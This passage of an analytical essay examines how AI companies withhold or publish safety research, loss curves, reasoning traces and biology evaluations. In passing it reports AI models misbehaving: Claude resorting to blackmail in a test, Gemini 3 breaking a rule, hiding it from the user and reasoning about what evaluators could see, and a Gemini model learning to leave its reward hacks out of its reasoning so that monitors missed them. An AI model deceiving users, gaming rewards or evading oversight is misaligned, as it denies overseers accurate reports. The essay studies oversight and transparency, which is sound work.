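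Whether a paper comes out after its six-month delay is weaker evidence of motive. By then a method has lost some of its value to rivals, but an unflattering comparison is also much less embarrassing, because both companies may have replaced the models. The changes that reviewers ask for would be better evidence. A reviewer worried about copying would cut the details of the method and keep the results, while one worried about embarrassment would do the opposite. An outside auditor with a list of submitted papers, decisions and requested changes could probably work out how much each motive mattered.

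### What staff say about OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Most other accounts of publishing at OpenAI and Anthropic are second-hand. In 2025, an outside AI safety researcher passed on remarks from unnamed current and former staff.

A former OpenAI policy researcher said that permission to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. If OpenAI mainly feared copying, those papers should have been easier to release, since rivals would want the solutions. The preference looks more like concern for reputation, though reviewers might also think papers with solutions are more useful. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people,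 had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

A senior technical employee at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second researcher there said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish, but teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

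These remarks come from a handful of people, two of whom were describing their current employer, and they may be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who praised OpenAI for how much valuable data it had recently published.

### Safety hoarding and its duller alternatives

Some AI safety researchers worry about safety hoarding, in which a company delays or avoids publishing an important safety method because it gains commercially from being the only one to have it. Customers may pay more for a model that behaves reliably. If regulators set a demanding safety standard, a company that alone knew how to meet it would have the market to itself. A company might also hold back a result until the public cares more about the subject. While the method stayed unpublished, other teams would spend time and computing power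 rediscovering it, and rivals would keep building more capable models without it.

One objection is that customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe. A bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global disaster, whichever AI supplier it chose. It cares much more about whether the model leaks its clients' data. On this view, an AI company would profit from keeping a safety method secret only if the method also prevented everyday failures.

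That may still be a large group. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks could be showing an early sign of dangerous misalignment, and it also costs someone money. There is some precedent, since researchers have found self-driving car companies treating safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Withholding safety research can also hurt a company, because companies build a reputation for safety partly by publishing, and a rival may discover the same method during the delay and get the credit. However, forcing companies to publish could backfire if they responded by doing less safety research or relabelling it as capability research.

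Much work probably goes unpublished because turning an internal result into a paper can take weeks, and many results are too small to be worth it. Even people who worry about hoarding think that reasons like these account for most of what stays unpublished. If effort is the main obstacle, the unpublished results should mostly be minor, whereas if companies are hoarding, they should be among the most useful. Staff tend to talk about the number of unpublished projects, but that number is weak evidence about hoarding. Stronger evidence would be outsiders repeatedly rediscovering important methods that a company had already been using for a year.

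Fear of bad publicity fits somewhere between the two. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and hostile headlines followed. A rival with similar results could withhold them to avoid such headlines rather than to protect a method.

### Methods that improve both safety and capability

Another reason to withhold safety research is that it may also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, is the best-known example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

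P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

This procedure works the same way for safety and for commercially useful skills. The model learns to refuse requests for instructions for making a poison if the people comparing answers prefer refusals, and it learns to give clear explanations and working code if they prefer those. A developer therefore can't publish the method for safety training without also revealing how to train the commercial skills.

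Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind together published an early version of training with human feedback in 2017, when neither company had a chatbot to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method then helped turn language models into chatbots, whose revenue paid for more capable models.

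Whether publishing RLHF was a mistake depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can test. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued in 2023 that the research had done more good than harm. He said that other techniques could have fixed many of the same commercial problems, that companies would increasingly have adopted something like RLHF anyway, and that researchers needed to get the basic method working before they could study harder alignment problems. His argument implies that secrecy would have delayed chatbots only a little. Critics reply that faster commercial success left less time to solve the harder alignment problems.

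A company that invented a method like RLHF today would have far more to lose by publishing it. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check unaided, has this problem now. A better way to judge a model's work can both catch deception and provide a better training signal for difficult tasks. One suggestion is to have a trusted intermediary decide which details a company could release safely. The intermediary would need to understand the method about as well as the company does, and in the case of RLHF, it might have found no details worth removing.

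### Does secrecy drive researchers away?

Scientists build careers on published work, so a company that restricts publication may find it harder to hire and keep them. Recent figures on DeepMind's staff are consistent with this. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

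Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggest the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. That shift probably led to the publication rules too, so departures and secrecy could rise together even if the rules caused nobody to leave.

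The leavers' destinations don't show whether the embargo on generative AI papers pushed them out, either. Of those who left in the year before the report, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If the staff accounts from OpenAI are accurate, people who cared above all about publishing would be unlikely to go there. Language-model specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners. The embargo could explain that difference, but these are also the specialists whom rivals most want to hire.

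A better test would be whether researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed left sooner than colleagues in the same field whose papers it approved. Monthly figures around the date of the new rules would also help, because a fall between 2023 and 2026 can't show whether departures sped up when the rules changed.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be less likely to release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold may be a poor example, because the embargo covers generative AI papers of strategic value. Her broader point, that researchers elsewhere will have less to build on, is harder to dispute.

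### Sharing with rivals but not the public

Companies can also share safety information with one another without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, runs the main arrangement for this. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) sets out what companies may share. The information must relate to vulnerabilities, such as a way of getting past a model's safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to break into a company's systems; or "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies that receive the information may use it only for safety and security purposes,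 such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents.

All three categories describe dangers, and none is specifically for safety methods, though a company could presumably share a defence along with the attack it stops. The agreement is therefore better suited to warning rivals about a new attack than to giving them a better way to train a model, which is what companies most fear rivals will copy. The forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year but does not say what they were.

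According to the forum, sharing information quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Limits on how shared information can be used reduce the competitive risk but can't remove it, because managers who learn of a rival's new capability can't forget it when they plan their own research. The forum also warns that companies will share less if doing so obliges them to report to the government. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient position for an industry body, since regulators might want the information that companies would withhold.

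Antitrust law also limits what competitors can share, because those that exchange sensitive business information may be suspected of coordinating against their customers. Warning a rival about an attack carries little risk, but exchanging release dates, prices or research budgets would carry much more, and so might agreeing to delay a product until everyone had adopted a safeguard. The forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the law prevents members from sharing safety methods or members prefer not to.

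In the disclosure models' terms, companies lose less by sharing privately because each gets something back. Private sharing doesn't start unraveling, because customers and regulators never see who contributed and so can't draw conclusions from a company's silence. Companies outside the group, such as xAI and DeepSeek, don't get the warnings.

### The capability figures of late 2026

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining measurements of a kind that AI companies had generally kept private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The company averages this loss over text that the model has not seen. Perplexity, another way to express the result, is e raised to the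 average loss.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. A commercially sensitive number would then become safety information, because outsiders would need it to check whether a company had kept to a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

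In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A rival could infer from these rates that OpenAI had found a much better way to pretrain its models, and roughly when, but not what it was.

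Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was "responding in kind" and released Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, lists the figures by model in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The table gives some of these figures, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

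| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
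| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last three rows are the most commercially revealing. They showed rivals that Anthropic had a model well ahead of anything it sold, including Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kaplan confirmed that the unreleased model with the lowest loss was the strongest in use inside the company. Readers started to work out the implications within hours. Lifland noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) that the gap between Fable 5.2 and the best internal model was about as large as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Another reader concluded from the graph that two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, had come from the same pretraining run.

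Anthropic withheld the names of the three unreleased models and gave only an upper limit on computing power. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms for much of the gain in ability, but a loss curve doesn't reveal the algorithms.

Without the ceiling, rivals could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the loss, which fell by 15 percent between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. That drop would imply about 26 times the computing power, using the illustrative exponent of −0.05 applied earlier to OpenAI's scaling curve and ignoring the error that no amount of computing removes. McCandlish's statement gives competitors reason to look for better methods instead of assuming that Anthropic simply spent more.

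Competitors learned more from the loss figures about how fast each company was improving than about which was ahead on this measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 1.2 per word. The one that uses 1.2 tokens per word has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that uses 1.5 has 0.8.

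Companies had treated such figures as sensitive, though not always as complete secrets. 机器之心 describes loss curves as among the most closely guarded information at leading laboratories, and Kaplan wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had included that model's loss on the company's own code. Outsiders had much less information about later models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's release as rare transparency because it finally gave evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. Anthropic had also begun to disclose more before December. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divided its computing power, which is also commercially sensitive.

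Anthropic's release also supported its side of a policy argument. Kaplan thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. The Sonnet models' capability scores, for example, rose by more than ten while their loss did not change. He also thinks developers could easily make loss look worse, and he fears that capping pretraining would push companies toward more intensive reinforcement learning, which could produce worse behaviour. On this last point, Anthropic released misalignment scores from its automated audits, in which lower is better. They fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, its largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

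Outside pressure may also have contributed. After OpenAI published, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said it had shared more than Anthropic had, and on 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures or, in Anthropic's case, to explain why the measure was poor. Anthropic published four days later. This resembles unraveling, because everyone knew Anthropic had such figures and its silence began to look bad once a rival had released its own.

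Both companies also had good news to report. OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's had been flat across three versions of Sonnet, but neither company released its loss curve until a year when its loss fell steeply. The threshold models would predict this timing, but it fits the safety reason equally well, because a steep fall would also make a company worry that AI was advancing too fast. If progress in pretraining stalls again, it will be easier to tell which reason mattered more, because a company that published for safety reasons should keep updating its curve.

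## Hidden model reasoning and the threat of distillation

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text in which it works through a problem. Rivals can train their own models on this text, so it is more useful to them than a loss curve, which shows how fast a company is improving but not how to catch up. It is also some of the best evidence safety researchers could have about why a model behaves as it does. By 2026, the largest American developers typically showed customers only summaries of it.

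### OpenAI's decision on o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. In its chain of thought, o1 breaks a problem into steps, corrects its mistakes and tries another approach when one fails. On AIME, a difficult exam for high-school mathematicians, it averaged 74 percent, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few traces as examples but otherwise chose to show users only a summary written by a model.

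OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists three considerations behind the decision to hide the model's chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explains only the last in much detail. A company that reads a model's reasoning might catch the model planning to manipulate a user, but only if the model writes freely. If the company trains the reasoning to follow its content rules or to please users, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the reasoning in this way. It also decided to hide the reasoning, because without such training it might contain things that OpenAI would not want users to read.

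This is a good argument for not polishing the reasoning. It also gives some support for hiding the raw text from ordinary users, although a warning label might have worked as well. It gives no reason to hide the text from safety researchers, who would be most interested in the passages that OpenAI did not want to show its customers.

A better argument for wide secrecy is that publishing traces could tempt a company to train its model's reasoning until it looked harmless. Embarrassing traces would make headlines, as Claude's blackmail in a fictional scenario did. Secrecy reduces that temptation, but it also lets a company train the reasoning this way without outsiders noticing. The argument doesn't apply to showing traces to a few researchers in confidence.

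OpenAI did not explain its remaining reason, competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on reasoning it had invested in. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can do the same without permission. Willison, a software developer, disliked the decision to hide the reasoning because customers had to pay for text they could not see. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that suited the new models.

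### What customers see in 2026

Other companies now do much the same. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and reports that commercial services typically return an answer and a short summary of the reasoning. The paper also estimates how much the summary leaves out for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which is possible because OpenAI bills customers for the hidden tokens and so has to report their number. The typical summary was about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter the length of the reasoning behind it.

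A summary of that length can still reveal very little about a model's reasoning. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini solved a problem about vectors, but its summary consisted mostly of statements that it would set up the equations, solve them and make each step clear, so nobody could tell from the summary whether the model had reasoned well.

Models that anyone can download are different, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows its full reasoning, as do Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss models. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the reasoning of a model that runs on other people's computers, but its concerns about user experience and unpolished reasoning were evidently not strong enough to prevent the release. Competition more easily explains why OpenAI hides the reasoning of its commercial models but not of gpt-oss, since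 rivals have less to gain by copying a model that OpenAI gives away.

### What a reasoning trace is worth to a rival

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much rivals could gain from full traces. Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher because its open traces allowed them to compare full reasoning with what a more secretive company would release. They trained two small student models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on R1's answers to 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. Some versions of each student were trained on only the answers, others also on summaries written to resemble OpenAI's, and others on the full traces. The table gives the percentage each student got right on competition mathematics, on an exam in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and on programming problems.

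| Training material from R1 | Qwen, maths | Qwen, exam | Qwen, coding | Llama, maths | Llama, exam | Llama, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |

Averaged over the three tests, Qwen scored about 12 points higher when trained on full traces than when trained on summaries, and Llama scored about 6 points higher. Answers and summaries left Qwen worse than it had been without any extra training. But full traces barely improved Qwen's mathematics, which was already good, and Llama got worse at programming whatever it was trained on.

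Summaries from a commercial model were even less useful. When GPT-5.4 mini was the teacher, Qwen scored 27.6 percent on the science exam after training on answers alone, and 1.6 percent after training on answers with OpenAI's summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know whether companies design their summaries to be hard to learn from.

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested how much of a reasoning trace a student model needs. They collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, and had other models shorten them while keeping the essential steps. They then did 48 training runs with students of up to 20 billion parameters. The next table gives the overall accuracy of three students that learned from Qwen3.5 through LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The compressed traces for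 these students averaged 14 percent of the original length.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |

Training on full traces gave the best overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method, but compressed traces preserved 94 to 96 percent of that accuracy in the runs shown here. Training on answers alone did worse, and it often failed completely when Griot and colleagues retrained all of a student's parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell to 18 percent, compared with 72 percent after training on full traces.

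The two experiments used different students and very different amounts of data, so any comparison between them is rough. Still, students learned nearly as much from traces compressed to a seventh of their length as from the originals, but almost nothing from OpenAI's summaries, at a quarter of the length. The difference seems to depend on whether the shorter text keeps the steps of the reasoning. Griot and colleagues found further support for this when they cut traces off at the length of the compressed ones. The smallest student and the Llama model usually learned less from these than from traces that another model had rewritten.

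A developer can't easily write one summary of a model's reasoning that satisfies everyone. Customers need the steps to follow the reasoning, but a rival can learn from a summary that includes them almost as well as from the full trace. Safety researchers may instead need to know whether the model considered deceiving someone or breaking a rule, which a summary could report while leaving out all the mathematics.

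How much a developer loses to rivals by showing a trace also depends on what those rivals can get elsewhere. R1's traces are free, and Zhang and colleagues found R1 comparable to GPT-5.4 mini and better on some tests, so hiding the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini may protect very little. The reasoning of a company's strongest model is probably worth much more, but outsiders can't measure this because they don't have the traces. The company could measure it by training one small model on its own traces and another on the best open ones, then publish the difference in their scores. This would be good evidence for or against its claim of competitive harm, and it wouldn't reveal any traces.

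Neither experiment shows how many months a serious competitor would save, because such a competitor would train much larger models and add its own reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning has also been partly recovered from what customers can see. Hiding it therefore slows determined copiers but doesn't stop them, while honest researchers lose access to it altogether.

### The accusations of February 2026

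R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, with reasoning that seemed competitive with o1's and a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Either DeepSeek distilled them even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, or it built R1 without doing so. In both cases, secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for less time than the company probably hoped, although DeepSeek might have caught up even sooner with the full traces.

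On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more detailed accusations, alleging that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
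| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, control of computers, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four fifths. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

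According to Anthropic, both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain text that resembled Claude's reasoning. This supports the competitive case for hiding traces, since rivals would hardly seek such text if it were worthless. But most of the exchanges targeted coding and tool use, where much of the value lies in what the model does. Hiding the reasoning can't protect abilities that customers have to see in the output, such as writing a program.

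The evidence comes mainly from companies that say rivals copied them. Anthropic said it had identified those responsible from internet addresses, account data and patterns of use, and in some cases from what other companies had seen on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records. Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and that Google recorded similar attempts on Gemini. These similar reports make it unlikely that the accusations are wholly invented, but all three companies would benefit if the government acted against Chinese competitors.

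Anthropic also used the post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. It said that distillation strengthens the case for these restrictions. The post came a month after the US government relaxed its licensing rules for some of those chips. The lobbying aim is a reason to look closely at the conclusions Anthropic drew from its figures, though it doesn't make the figures false.

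The weakest of these is about how much the copying achieved. Anthropic wrote that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, their progress does not show that they can overcome the chip restrictions through innovation. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the gain, and Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that outsiders can barely measure it. Anthropic also argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits copying. That is plausible, but Anthropic also said that distillation provides abilities at a fraction of the usual cost, which would make it especially attractive to a company that is short of chips. Without figures, readers can't tell which effect is larger.

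Just Security proposes escalating in stages, from export restrictions on the three companies to sanctions that would bar them from business with Americans. It also addresses the charge that American developers are hypocritical, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, sometimes in ways that may have broken the rules. This is a fair objection to the developers' indignation, but being copied can cost them money even if they copied from others first.

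It is unclear how far the law protects developers against distillation. Just Security calls it a novel question whether outputs extracted for this purpose count as trade secrets. Hidden reasoning seems more likely to qualify than published answers, because the developer has kept it secret. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to hide reasoning traces.

Anthropic also argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without protection. This is a stronger safety reason than the one OpenAI gave for its secrecy about GPT-4, because the copier gets the abilities without doing any of the safety work. But it is an argument against large-scale copying, not against letting a researcher read a few hundred traces.

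### What outsiders can no longer check

Outsiders who can see enough of a model's reasoning can compare it with what the model does. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a test in which Gemini 3 ran as an agent, using an example from an official Google tutorial, and received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model recognised an explicit rule and saw that it could comply safely by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about what evaluators would be able to observe. Someone who read only the final output would have had little reason to suspect anything. Someone who read a summary of the reasoning could have missed it too, if the model that wrote the summary had left out the incriminating sentence.

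Such checks assume that the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, as did OpenAI's 2024 argument for monitoring. Training can destroy that connection, and Google has published unusually direct evidence of how. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

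Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

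If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the 26 percent rise was in the number of hacks, it would have left 11 of 100 hacks unmentioned at the start and about 46 of 126 at the end, roughly four times as many. A monitor that only searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. The evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any product. But it supports OpenAI's decision not to train the reasoning, and it also shows why that decision did not require secrecy, since the damage came from a penalty in training and not from outsiders reading the text. Google could have published every trace from the second run afterwards without changing what the model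 had learned.

No outsider could have discovered any of this, because it took traces from the beginning and end of a training run that nobody outside Google knew about, and knowledge of where the penalty had been applied. Outsiders also could not have discovered the errors in training, monitoring and evaluation that Anthropic admitted to in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The public learns about such mistakes only if the developer finds them and decides to report them.

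OpenAI has studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. Its researchers recommend tracking this throughout training, because a model may later stop putting such thoughts into words. If it does, someone who sees only the finished model, even with full access to its reasoning, can't tell whether it stopped having these thoughts or only stopped expressing them.

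New tests can also reveal problems long after a model's release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist. A model with this ability could more easily leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, so researchers would want to re-examine its old traces.

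Reasoning traces may become less informative anyway. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. The more a model reasons this way, the less anyone can learn from the text to copy or check the model. Outsiders who see only summaries would have trouble noticing how much reasoning was missing from the traces.

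### Access without publication

The easiest remedy is to publish figures instead of reasoning traces. Google's disclosure about the accidental penalty contained nothing that a rival could use to train a model. Nor would a statement in every system card about whether any part of training had rewarded or penalised the reasoning. If a company left out such a statement, the reason could be fear of embarrassment, but not of distillation. The weakness is that outsiders have to trust the company's figures.

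To check them, someone from outside has to read the originals. A few people already do. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* introduces Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, as someone who has read more raw chain of thought than nearly anyone. METR has also had access to raw reasoning.

This kind of access need not help much with distillation, which takes far more text than most safety checks. Zhang and colleagues trained their student models on 10,000 examples, and Griot and colleagues used about 280,000. To confirm Google's result, a reviewer could take 100 hacks from the start of the run and 100 from the end. The standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 6 percentage points, which is small compared with the 25-point difference Google found. The reviewer would have to search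 more than 200 traces to find those hacks, but could do so on the company's computers and take away only the counts. Rare behaviour would require a larger search, but not necessarily copying more text.

Opening access to researchers in general is riskier. Anthropic said that copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and it now checks applicants for these more strictly. Zhang and colleagues note that raw traces may also repeat confidential instructions, safety policies or private information from a user. Researchers can avoid exposing users' information by supplying their own prompts, but a developer would still have reason to limit how many traces each researcher could collect.

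The main drawback of vetted access is that the company chooses who gets it and for which models. A reviewer who depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish a harsh finding, and other scientists can't repeat the work. Reviewers may also see only the finished model, when the important evidence is in its training.

Developers could reduce both problems by releasing traces from models they no longer sell. By then, rivals can usually get better reasoning from newer open models, so they should gain little from the release. Researchers anywhere could apply new tests to the old traces and compare them with the summaries that customers saw at the time. Old traces can still embarrass a company, and some might contain dangerous technical details that it would have to remove.

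## Details withheld to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities

Developers who withhold details about biological weapons from their publications usually cite the risk of misuse rather than the risk of copying by competitors. The concern has some basis, since the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described several cases in 2026 in which scientific researchers used its models to develop such weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a good deal about how they test for this danger and guard against it, but they withhold most of what an outsider would need to repeat the tests or inspect the filters.

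### Biology tests and filters in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two levels of biological danger. A model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to help judge whether a model has reached the High level. It set the thresholds for three of these tests at about the 80th percentile of expert scores, and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test at the score of the experts' most common answers.

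| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the test of tacit knowledge, this adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60 and lifts Astra over the threshold. Readers can see how much the result depends on that choice, and disagree with it, without seeing the questions. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI admits that some of those thresholds were hard to set, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set them.

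Anthropic relies more on expert opinion. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reports how specialists rated the model's help in planning catastrophic scenarios, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the scale but not the scenarios, so readers can't tell whether the chemists disagreed because they tried different things or because they had different standards.

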